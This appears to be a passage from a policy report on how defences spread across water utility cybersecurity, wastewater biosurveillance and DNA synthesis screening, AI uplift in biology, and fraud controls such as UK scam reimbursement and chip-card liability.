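No equivalent federal requirement had replaced it by late 2026. EPA has instead enforced the existing law more strictly, with more inspections from 2024 (Calma, *The EPA is cracking down on cybersecurity threats*). AWWA supports a bill to create an independent body, like the one for the electricity grid, that would write minimum requirements under EPA's oversight. This suggests that AWWA's members can accept some requirements, although they would presumably have more influence over such a body than over EPA.

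After a wave of cyberattacks on water utilities in July 2026, two Senate Democrats introduced a bill to set security standards, which Republicans and the industry have long resisted (Willson, *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, 2026). The Water Cyber Shield Act pairs more federal oversight with more resources, on the grounds that utilities can't strengthen their defences without those resources (Senator Schiff's office, *Summary Water Cyber Shield Act*, 2026). In October, Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky were still calling for a federal plan that would strengthen defences at large utilities and give small ones hands-on help (*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, 2026).

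Standards would also have drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service points out that many systems struggle to meet existing requirements. If utilities had to send their assessments to a regulator, the collected assessments would become a target because they would list the utilities' weaknesses.

### Access gained and damage done

An intruder can reach a control system without causing harm, and most publicly known intrusions at water utilities have had limited physical effects.

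| Incident | Access | Known effects |
|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state campaign (US warning in February 2024) | Networks in several sectors, including water, for at least five years in some cases | No publicly confirmed physical disruption |
| Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, November 2023 | A controller at one booster station | Staff ran the station by hand, and the water supply continued |
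| Bremanger, Norway, April 2025 | Controls at a dam | A valve stayed open for about four hours, with no injuries |
| US water systems, July 2026 | More than 100 internet-exposed systems targeted | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation |

US agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis. If they are right, the group was keeping its access in reserve, so the lack of damage so far is weak evidence that the danger is small.

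The Aliquippa attack came six weeks after EPA withdrew its memorandum. CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran, was putting slogans on the screens of controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. The controller at Aliquippa still had its default password, which a security check should catch. But even if the memorandum had stayed in force, only about a quarter of utilities would have been checked by then, because inspections happen every three years.

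By April 2026, Iranian-affiliated attackers were disrupting operational technology at some US water systems, according to a joint warning published by EPA (2026). The largest wave of attacks came in late July. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes attacks in at least seven states within days, in which intruders locked utilities out of their controllers. Reported effects included flooding and a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (Kann and Yamanouchi, 2026) reports that two Georgia systems disclosed breaches and that Clayton County officials were investigating whether an attack had caused a temporary loss of water service.

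SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that CISA later counted more than 100 targeted systems across at least 12 states and said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. That description is generous, since an earlier alert from CISA (2026) mentioned boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. Still, none of these agencies described poisoned water or a long regional loss of supply. Most water systems are not connected to one another, so an attack on one normally affects one community.

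When SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026) appeared in August, officials suspected Iran but had not confirmed its involvement. In November the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that CyberAv3ngers had moved on from slogans to changing how controllers behave and falsifying the readings operators see. According to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months preparing for this. False readings are more dangerous than a locked screen because staff may not realise they need to take over.

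The record of incidents is unreliable. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 report describes a hacker's attempt in 2021 to add dangerous amounts of lye to the water in Oldsmar, Florida, but a former city manager has attributed the event to an employee's mistake. EPA's inspector general also found weaknesses in how incidents are reported, so some attacks may be missing from the record.

### Protection without patches

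CyberAv3ngers attacked controllers that were reachable from the internet and did not rely on undisclosed flaws. A utility can disconnect an old controller from the internet without replacing or patching it, which is the best reply to the claim that long equipment lives leave infrastructure defenceless. Most of the compensating controls that US agencies recommend are cheap compared with new equipment.

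| Measure | What it achieves | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Take controllers off the internet and route remote access through a secure gateway | Outsiders can't reach the controller directly | Connections that nobody has documented |
| Separate office and control networks | An intruder in the billing system can't easily reach the pumps | Staff need an accurate map of the network |
| Keep the controller's key switch in "run" | Blocks unauthorised changes to its program | Staff have to unlock it for legitimate changes |
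| Practise manual operation | Water keeps flowing when a controller fails | Needs enough trained people |
| Keep clean backups of controller programs | Staff can restore control sooner | A contractor may hold the only copy |

These measures can spread much faster than new equipment. Take 1,000 insecure controllers with a 20-year life. Normal replacement would protect 50 of them in a year. If owners also isolated 60% of the rest in that year, they would protect another 570. (The 60% is invented, and isolation gives less complete protection than a secure controller.)

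The July attacks provide some evidence that the approach works. The FBI and EPA found that the harm depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. In Minnesota, where attackers targeted at least 30 municipal facilities, staff isolated affected systems and prevented major health risks, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

Isolation is difficult, however. The most common route in July was a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. CISA warned that operators, suppliers or contractors may have installed such modems without documenting them, and that routine scans can miss them, so even utilities with mature security programmes had to check for them. Where two or three people look after a whole town, they may also rely on remote access to avoid driving to every pump and tank, so disconnecting it would take up staff time every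 day.

Contractors create another weakness. The FBI and EPA noticed that third parties had provided several victims with similar network set-ups, so one poor design can expose many utilities that aren't physically connected. This arrangement could also speed up defence, since a contractor can fix the design for every customer, much as cPanel did for web servers. But a utility that leaves everything to its contractor may be unable to recover alone, so WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* tells utilities to keep their own backups of controller code.

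Disconnecting controllers from the internet is also less effective against a patient state group that enters through the office network. Separate networks and monitoring matter more against such a group, but small utilities rarely have the expertise for either. The FBI and EPA still recommend replacing unsupported equipment. Where replacement has to wait, they recommend compensating controls and a firm retirement date.

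### What free help has achieved

Good national figures on how many utilities use these measures are hard to find, and GAO criticised EPA for lacking a strategy that would let it measure progress. The number of utilities using federal help gives a rough indication of adoption. Between 2023 and March 2024, EPA assessed security at 191 water or wastewater systems, a tiny share of the sector, although participants from more than 3,000 systems had attended its training since late 2021.

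DEF CON Franklin, a project of the DEF CON hacker conference, the University of Chicago and NRWA, has sent volunteers to small utilities since late 2024. They change default passwords, set up stronger logins, map networks and write plans for responding to attacks. The project's founder, Jake Braun, told Cybersecurity Dive that almost none of the utilities had written instructions for what to do in an attack. By summer 2026 the project had placed 27 volunteers with 21 utilities in seven states and was still working with six. It had recruited nearly 450 people, according to SiliconANGLE, so a shortage of willing experts was not the main limit on how many utilities it helped.

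Utilities often lacked the time to accept help. Some dropped out to deal with lead pipes or chemical contamination, which were reasonable priorities. The project also found most of the free offers from security companies useless to small utilities, because they required an expensive device or a consultant to interpret the results, which Braun said the utilities couldn't afford.

A separate training pilot had the same difficulty. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports that staff called more than 1,100 utilities, but only a handful started the course. In total, 72 utilities began it, including those recruited in other ways, and 43 finished. In a survey of participants, the most common reasons for not acting on the training were a lack of security staff and a lack of money. Over half of the utilities that heard about the course from an industry association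 completed it, compared with a third of the others.

The institute also concludes that personal coaching made a large difference, reporting that 76.7% of coached utilities finished, compared with 23.3% of those without a coach. These can't be completion rates, because 76.7% of the 60 coached utilities is 46, and only 43 utilities finished in total. The figures look like shares of the 43 finishers, which would mean that 33 of the 60 coached utilities finished, as did 10 of the 12 without a coach. The pilot is therefore poor evidence that coaching works, but it doesn't show that coaching is useless, because the more capable utilities may have been the ones that declined a coach.

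In August 2026, DEF CON Franklin and NRWA moved from occasional visits to a shared service, the Water Watch Center. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center pays security companies to monitor the networks of utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people, and the companies pool what they learn about attacks. This suits a town with no security staff much better than a course or a checklist, because the companies do the ongoing work.

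By late November the centre was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*), and more than 100 systems had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). That is about 0.2% of the roughly 45,000 that qualify by size, and a utility that makes contact may not yet have any monitoring. Reaching them all would take about 130 years if another 100 joined every 15 weeks, or two and a half years if the total doubled every 15 weeks. The faster rate would require far more money and monitoring staff, but NRWA's state affiliates already serve more than 31,000 utilities, so the centre has a trusted way to reach most of the eligible ones.

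## Disease surveillance and other biological defences

Testing sewage can help defend against biological attack, because infected people shed traces of viruses and bacteria that laboratories can find in wastewater. Biosurveillance is the routine collection of such evidence, from sewers, hospitals or airports, to notice outbreaks early. Much of today's wastewater monitoring began during the COVID-19 pandemic. It can detect both natural and deliberate outbreaks, but a health agency that has detected a disease still needs a way to stop it spreading.

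### From a sample to protection

A laboratory extracts the genetic material from a sample and either tests it for particular pathogens or sequences it (reads the order of its chemical letters). Software compares the result with known organisms and flags anything new or unusually common. Analysts rule out contamination and error, often by testing a second sample or looking for patients, and officials decide whether to warn the public. These steps produce only information, and protection depends on clinics testing people, companies making vaccines, and households and employers using masks or cleaning the air.

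If cases double every four days, an outbreak detected two weeks earlier has about one-eleventh as many cases at detection (2^(14/4) ≈ 11), for example about 100 instead of 1,100. The response also starts with about one-eleventh as many cases, provided that the steps between detection and response take no longer than they would have.

Officials may well take longer to confirm an early signal, because a few fragments of unfamiliar sequence in sewage are less convincing than a ward full of patients. If they need ten extra days, only four of the 14 days gained remain, and the response starts with half as many cases rather than an eleventh. If the response depends on a vaccine that no factory can produce before a certain date, earlier detection doesn't bring that date forward.

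### What wastewater monitoring can find

By 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) wastewater monitoring system covered well over a thousand sites, serving roughly two fifths of Americans. Most of this monitoring uses tests for specific pathogens. These tests are cheap and sensitive, but nobody can design one for a new pathogen until it has been sequenced. The system also misses homes with septic tanks, which are about a fifth of the US total.

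Untargeted sequencing reads a sample of all the genetic material in sewage, so in principle it can find a pathogen that nobody was looking for. But human viruses make up a tiny part of that material. To take an invented ratio, if one fragment in 100 million came from a new virus, a laboratory would have to sequence about a billion fragments to expect ten from it. Detecting an outbreak takes more sequencing when fewer people are infected.

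Catching an outbreak while it is small is valuable because, with a four-day doubling time, it takes nearly four weeks to grow from 0.01% of the population to 1%. Laboratories can reduce the cost of sequencing by first enriching the sample for respiratory viruses, but enrichment favours relatives of known viruses, so it is less useful against a truly new pathogen.

Governments have not expanded these systems steadily. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the annual budget of the CDC's wastewater monitoring system from about $125 million to $25 million. *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026) reports that US states and localities have lost an estimated $11.4 billion in pandemic response funds since January 2025, although that money paid for much more than surveillance. *New Diseases Threaten Public Health as Trump's Cuts Leave US Unprepared* (Armour, 2026) reports that gaps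 in government monitoring could let dangerous diseases go undetected.

The recent cuts are only part of the problem. Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) also blames long neglect, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the US system is structurally unable to detect and respond to some classes of threat. If so, restoring the budget would not be enough to close those gaps.

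European governments have expanded some biological defences and cut others. England's wastewater programme covered about three quarters of the population before the government stopped routine COVID-19 sampling in 2022. In 2025 the UK government announced £1 billion for a biosecurity centre at Weybridge, which deals mainly with animal disease. An EU directive in force since January 2025 requires member states to set up health monitoring of urban wastewater, with national laws due by mid-2027. However, EU governments agreed in 2024 to take about €1 billion from the union's health programme.

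### Protection that works before anyone identifies the pathogen

Masks, ventilation, air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light can reduce the spread of an airborne disease before anyone has identified it. The Wells–Riley model, a standard way to estimate the risk of airborne infection in a room, gives the chance of infection as 1 − e^(−d), where d is the dose a person inhales. Doubling the supply of clean air halves d, so a 10% risk falls to about 5%. Cleaner air does little against diseases that spread by touch, food or insects.

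Cleaner indoor air can stop an outbreak only if many buildings have it. Suppose that each case infects 1.5 other people, and that cleaner air halves transmission in the buildings that have it. Transmission has to fall by more than a third for the outbreak to shrink, so the improvements would have to reach the buildings where more than two thirds of transmission occurs. Like industrial controllers, ventilation systems last for decades, and few owners will replace one early to prevent a hypothetical epidemic. Portable filters are quicker to install if someone has already bought them.

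Slowing the spread matters because vaccines take time. Governments and vaccine developers have set a goal of having a vaccine ready for authorisation 100 days after they identify a new pathogen. With a four-day doubling time, 100 days is 25 doublings, enough to turn one case into more than 30 million. If masks and cleaner air stretched the doubling time to 20 days, one case would become 32. (Real outbreaks also slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour.)

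Authorising a vaccine also doesn't protect people immediately. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, notes that even in the fastest vaccine rollout in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Regulators in each country have to approve a vaccine, and people have to accept it. Stockpiled masks can reach people much sooner if the government has replaced expired stock and planned the deliveries. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats detection, readiness and response as parts of one strategy, which makes sense because each achieves little alone.

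### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some biological defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, act before an outbreak. Researchers routinely send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the federal health preparedness agency ASPR, describes US guidance under which the supplier checks for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, known as sequences of concern, and verifies that the customer has a legitimate use for them.

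Screening by one supplier protects the public much less if a dangerous customer can buy from another, whereas a patched server is safer even if nobody else patches. In a model that Sentinel Bio developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% made almost no difference, but the benefit rose quickly once coverage passed 50% to 60%. IFP sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening by 2030, with 90% of suppliers able to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those did it well, a supplier picked at random would catch a dangerous order 72% of the time.

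The strategy relies on deterrence to compensate for incomplete screening, since an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen risks being reported to the police. Its analogy is LoJack, a hidden tracker that reduced car theft in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison overstates the value of partial coverage, because car thieves steal repeatedly, so a small risk each time adds up, whereas someone planning a biological attack may need only one successful order. It also fits poorly with the model's own result that low coverage achieves almost nothing.

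Estimates of screening coverage depend on whether they count capacity or companies. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen voluntarily, has long put their share of world gene-synthesis capacity at about 80%. But the 80% target is for companies, and small suppliers matter as much as large ones because an attacker needs only one. Of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Full compliance in all three would cover only 69% of them, so meeting the target would also require compliance in other countries or voluntary screening.

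| Place | Who has to buy from, or be, a supplier that screens | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Recipients of federal life-science funding have to buy from one | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | No general legal duty as of June 2026 | Voluntary guidance; the government has made a mandate a priority |
| European Union | No EU-wide duty as of June 2026 | The proposed Biotech Act includes screening |

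US policy on DNA synthesis screening has moved slowly. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), told federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen orders, but it let suppliers vouch for their own screening. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement, which arrived 15 months after its deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* By October 2027, almost three and a half years will have passed since the original framework.

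The new version is considerably stronger. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening systems, and suppliers will have to check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, and requires new ones to refuse jobs that a verified system has not authorised.

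However, privately funded laboratories can still buy from anyone. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out another gap: the policy encourages manufacturers to exchange or buy back machines already in use but doesn't require it. In the same article, Drew Endy of Stanford considers verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. NTI notes that NIST's duties depend on available funding and that a later administration could change the policy. Two bills in Congress would instead put screening into law.

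Screening gene orders is fairly cheap, but suppliers that skip it are still cheaper. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) warned that a voluntary system therefore favours them. In a study that IFP cites, checking a customer by hand cost $14.04, which is 7% to 20% of the price of a typical gene order ($70 to $210). AI assistance cut the cost to $1.18, at most 1.7% of the price, with accuracy at least as good. AI can make screening easier to adopt, but it doesn't give an indifferent supplier a reason to screen.

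Foreign suppliers may have a reason to screen orders if they want to sell to American researchers. At least one German company adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the US market to spread screening abroad without a treaty. This could extend the policy well beyond the quarter of suppliers based in the United States, though one company is thin evidence. To comply, customers will need the public list of approved suppliers that US officials will keep, but the list also removes some of the uncertainty that deterrence depends on.

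A British analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year. Those figures imply costs of about £60 million a year. The estimated return depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of a pandemic from synthetic DNA, and no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon.

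### How much AI lowers the skill barrier

Kapoor and Narayanan argue, in a reply to Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that even if AI makes information easier to get, a biological attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and the tacit know-how that comes from laboratory work. If these obstacles hold, governments have longer to put defences in place than a hospital has to install a software patch.

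The best evidence on skill comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with some of their safeguards turned off. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group.

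That is only partly reassuring. With nine successes in total, the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters. The AI group got further in 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later statistical model estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. The internet group's results also show that some beginners can do this work without AI if they have the equipment and time.

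Wrong advice from the AI held participants back, as did their lack of manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that such errors were common. Models from 2026 advised more accurately, so this part of the barrier is already shrinking, but better advice does not improve manual skill. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience offers weak security, because foundational laboratory skills can be enough for misuse.

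AI helps much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also cites a test of laboratory troubleshooting in which the best model scored 43.8% and virologists scored 22.1% in their own specialities. The review suggests that people with some university training may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues' trial provides little evidence about such people.

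More recent evidence is sparse. In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* that neither its Beam model nor Kimi K3 gave novices material help in planning laboratory work. The trial was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody tested the plans. It also compared one model with another, which is a poor way to measure how much either adds to an internet search.

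Automation could remove some of the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments on DNA. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare the chemicals and deal with breakdowns, and the research did not test whether a novice could misuse the system. AI is already useful to trained scientists in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a common laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient.

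Trials of this kind can't keep up with the models. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last laboratory session, and by then developers had released newer systems. Defenders who waited for proof that AI had removed the skill barrier would lose much of the time the barrier gives them to prepare. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months and urges AI companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

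### Where biology allows more delay than software, and where it allows less

Slow adoption of defences is less dangerous in biology than in software while an attack is still being prepared. Attackers reached WordPress sites 90 minutes after the fix came out, and one working exploit can be used against thousands of organisations. In Hong and colleagues' biology trial, 94% of participants failed to finish in eight weeks, even though they were given a laboratory. An attacker who has to find equipment and order materials gives suppliers and the police several chances to notice. Defenders also have far fewer organisations to persuade, since there are about 200 makers of gene-length DNA, compared with some 50,000 American water utilities.

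Once a contagious disease is spreading, delay is much more dangerous than in software. A company can close its website for a day and restore its files from a backup, but deaths can't be reversed. Defenders no longer benefit from the attacker's slow preparation, because the disease spreads without further effort and reaches countries that had no part in the original failure. Vaccines have no equivalent of cPanel's forced update, which protected nearly all servers within about a week.

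Neglect is also harder to notice in biological defences than in software. Criminals look for flaws in software every day, so a company that stops patching has a fair chance of finding out that it is vulnerable. A government can let its mask stockpile expire or close its monitoring sites and see no ill effects until the next outbreak, which may be years away.

The extra time before an attack is therefore most valuable for defences that take years to build, such as cleaner indoor air and vaccine factories, since officials can't improvise them once people are ill. Screening can be introduced sooner, but Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) acknowledge in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that advances in AI and biotechnology could make it less robust than they had hoped. They also know of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop machines. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio,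 is now also funding work on other points in the supply chain, including contract laboratories and collections of live pathogens.

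## Fraud controls and who bears the loss

Fraud costs people money every day, so weak fraud controls are noticed much sooner than an expired mask stockpile. But the organisation that could have stopped a fraud often loses nothing. A telephone company carries the scammer's call and a bank opens the account that receives the money, while the victim bears the loss. Regulators or card networks have changed who pays in a few cases, and the results help show whether liability makes defences spread faster.

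### How much fraud involves AI

Fraudsters impersonated relatives and invented investments long before AI, but AI lets them do it more convincingly and to more people at once. A criminal can clone a child's voice from a recording and phone a parent, pretending to be the child in distress, or advertise an investment club with a fake video of a celebrity. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles public complaints about internet crime, describes scammers using AI to hold thousands of conversations, each worded differently for its target.

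The FBI counted AI-related complaints in that report for the first time. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests to companies) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
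| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The 4.3% could be far from the true share because it depends on what victims noticed and reported. The FBI believes many victims don't realise that a scammer used AI, and some may blame AI for an ordinary fake. Even where a criminal did use AI, the fraud might have worked without it, so the $893 million is not an estimate of the losses that AI caused.

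The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. This figure and the federation's estimate for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have corrected for victims who never report but kept the FBI's AI share.

Other official figures don't separate out fraud that uses AI. Americans told the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, that they lost about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, roughly 25% more than in 2024. The agency thinks the 2024 total could have been as high as $195.9 billion if unreported cases are included, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking industry's trade body, sorts the £1.28 billion stolen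 in 2025 by type of fraud. In a foreword to the report, BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, reports 62% more scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025. Losses to scams in which the victim makes the payment rose by 19%, so either the banks stopped a larger share of the attempts or the additional ones were less effective.

### Five controls

| Control | Who has to act | Who benefits | How far it has spread |
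|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger login and payment checks | Banks, online services and their customers | Account holders, and banks that refund them | UK rules have covered most online card payments since 2022; many businesses still lack two-factor login |
| Call authentication | Every telephone company on a call's route | People who receive calls | Mandatory on modern US networks since 2021, with gaps in older ones |
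| Payee-name checks | The payer's bank and the payee's bank | People and firms paying by bank transfer | About 90% of UK transfers from 2020; euro-area banks since October 2025 |
| Payment delays | The payer's bank | Victims, and banks that reimburse them | UK banks have been able to hold suspicious payments for up to four business days since October 2024 |
| Confirmation by a second channel | The payer | The payer | No reliable figures |

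Stronger login methods require something besides a password, usually a one-time code sent to the customer's phone. Most British businesses lack two-factor login, but UK payment rules made such checks routine for online shopping by March 2022. Losses from purchases with stolen card details fell from £412.5 million in 2021 to £360.5 million in 2023, but had risen to £423.5 million by 2025. UK Finance explains that criminals now trick customers into reading out their codes.

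The codes still seem to limit the damage, since the average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. A passkey, a cryptographic key that stays on the customer's device and works only on the genuine site, would leave the customer with no code to give away. But it would not stop deceived customers from logging in and sending the money themselves.

With a payee-name check, the payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name matches the account number. This catches a criminal who sends a house buyer new bank details in the solicitor's name. In Britain, scams that send money to someone other than the intended payee accounted for over half of payment-scam losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. The check doesn't help when the victim knows the name on the account but wrongly trusts its owner. Losses to those scams, such as fake investments and goods that never arrive,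 rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million.

Delays are useful because stolen money is hard to get back. British firms that sent reimbursable scam payments recovered only 16% of the value, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). A delay also gives someone else a chance to step in. Under one British scheme, bank staff call the police when a customer seems to be paying a fraudster. In April 2025, a couple who had paid £16,000 for guttering returned to their branch for another £15,000 while the two roofers waited outside in a van. The police arrested the roofers. UK Finance credits the scheme with saving £58.8 million in 2025 from about 12,000 calls, or nearly £4,900 a call.

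The cheapest control is to confirm a request through another channel, such as ringing a colleague on a known number. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video meeting with fake versions of senior colleagues. That loss nearly equals all the AI-related business email losses the FBI recorded for 2025, so a few incidents can change such totals substantially.

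Better fakes weaken any control that relies on the customer to recognise them, including most warnings and staff training. A payee-name check or a call back to a known number still works, however convincing the fake is.

### Call authentication: a mandate that older networks escaped

Scammers often display a false number, such as a bank's, on the victim's phone. Under the American caller-verification system, STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's telephone company attaches a digital signature recording how confident the company is that the caller is entitled to use the number, and the recipient's company checks the signature. Congress required the system in December 2019, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave large companies until 30 June 2021 to install it on networks that carry calls as internet data. Many smaller companies had until 2023.

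Older networks can't carry the signature, and the FCC let the companies that run them work on a solution instead of installing one. A single old network along a call's route removes the signature, so a company that upgrades gets little benefit until the others do too. If a call crosses three networks and each has, hypothetically, an 80% chance of being modern, the signature arrives only 51% of the time. In April 2025, nearly four years after the main deadline, the FCC proposed extending the requirement to older networks.

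A signature also proves only that the caller is allowed to use the number, so a fraudster can rent a number legitimately and use a cloned voice on an authenticated call. In April 2026 the FTC's chairman told senators that robocalls were a growing threat, largely from overseas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Warns of Rising Robocall Threat Driven by AI, Foreign Scammers* (2026). The mandate got authentication installed across much of the network. But telephone companies don't reimburse scam victims, so they have much less reason to stop fraud that the mandate doesn't cover than to comply with it.

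### Chip cards: moving the loss to shops

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate card. A chip produces a new code each time. American shops had to buy new terminals to read chips, but the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss from a counterfeit, so shops had little reason to spend the money.

In many other countries, governments drove the switch to chip cards during the 2000s. In the United States, the card networks drove it, according to the Kansas City Fed. The networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that, from 1 October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal would bear the loss when someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card.

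Around the time of the liability shift, 392,000 merchant locations accepted chip cards. By early 2019 about 3.5 million did, or roughly 75% of storefronts, according to PYMNTS. These figures imply that only about 8% were ready when the rule took effect, despite at least three years' notice. Most shops apparently waited until they faced the loss. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants' share of fraud losses rose significantly after the shift, and expected it to fall again as more merchants installed chip terminals.

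Visa (2019) advertised an 87% fall in counterfeit fraud by March 2019, but according to its small print, this covers only merchants that had fully adopted chips. By March 2018, the fall was about 75% at chip-equipped merchants but 46% across all merchants, according to Fox Business' *Why U.S. Counterfeit Credit Card Fraud Is Down 75%*. Fuel stations were among the slowest to adopt chips because replacing their pumps' card readers was expensive. American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* notes that the networks moved the stations' deadline from 2017 to 2020.

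This is good evidence that liability speeds adoption, though there was no comparison group. Banks were issuing chip cards at the same time, and large thefts of card data from retailers had already made shops nervous. Even with a proven technology and a clear financial penalty, adoption took about seven years from the first announcement to reach three quarters of storefronts.

### Reimbursement in the UK: moving the loss to banks

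In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal persuades the victim to send money. Because the customer approved the payment, British banks long had no general duty to refund it. Many large banks joined a voluntary code, and in 2023 its members reimbursed 68% of their customers' losses, compared with 17% for most other firms.

Since 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required all payment firms to reimburse eligible scam victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half. Charging the receiving firm was the bigger change, because receiving firms had generally paid nothing, even when they gave criminals accounts. The rule doesn't cover international payments or most transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. Seers reported for Reuters that no other country required reimbursement for these scams as of June 2026.

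The PSR (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, in the first 18 months, to March 2026. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. In the first quarter of 2026 they paid out £72.6 million, the most in any quarter so far. The 88% excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. Frontier Economics found that reimbursement of all confirmed scam losses rose from 54% to 65%, with individual firms ranging from 21% to 94%.

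The PSR commissioned Frontier Economics to find out whether the rule also prevented fraud. The evaluation compared the year after the rule began with April to December 2023 and found that scam losses were about 21% lower, or £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. One firm outside the voluntary code said its new exposure led the chief executive to order a review of its controls. It then introduced holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about 50% below forecast.

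That pattern fits the theory that firms act when they have to pay, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next anyway. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no exempt firms to compare them with. The interviews strengthen the case considerably, because firms described investments made specifically to avoid paying.

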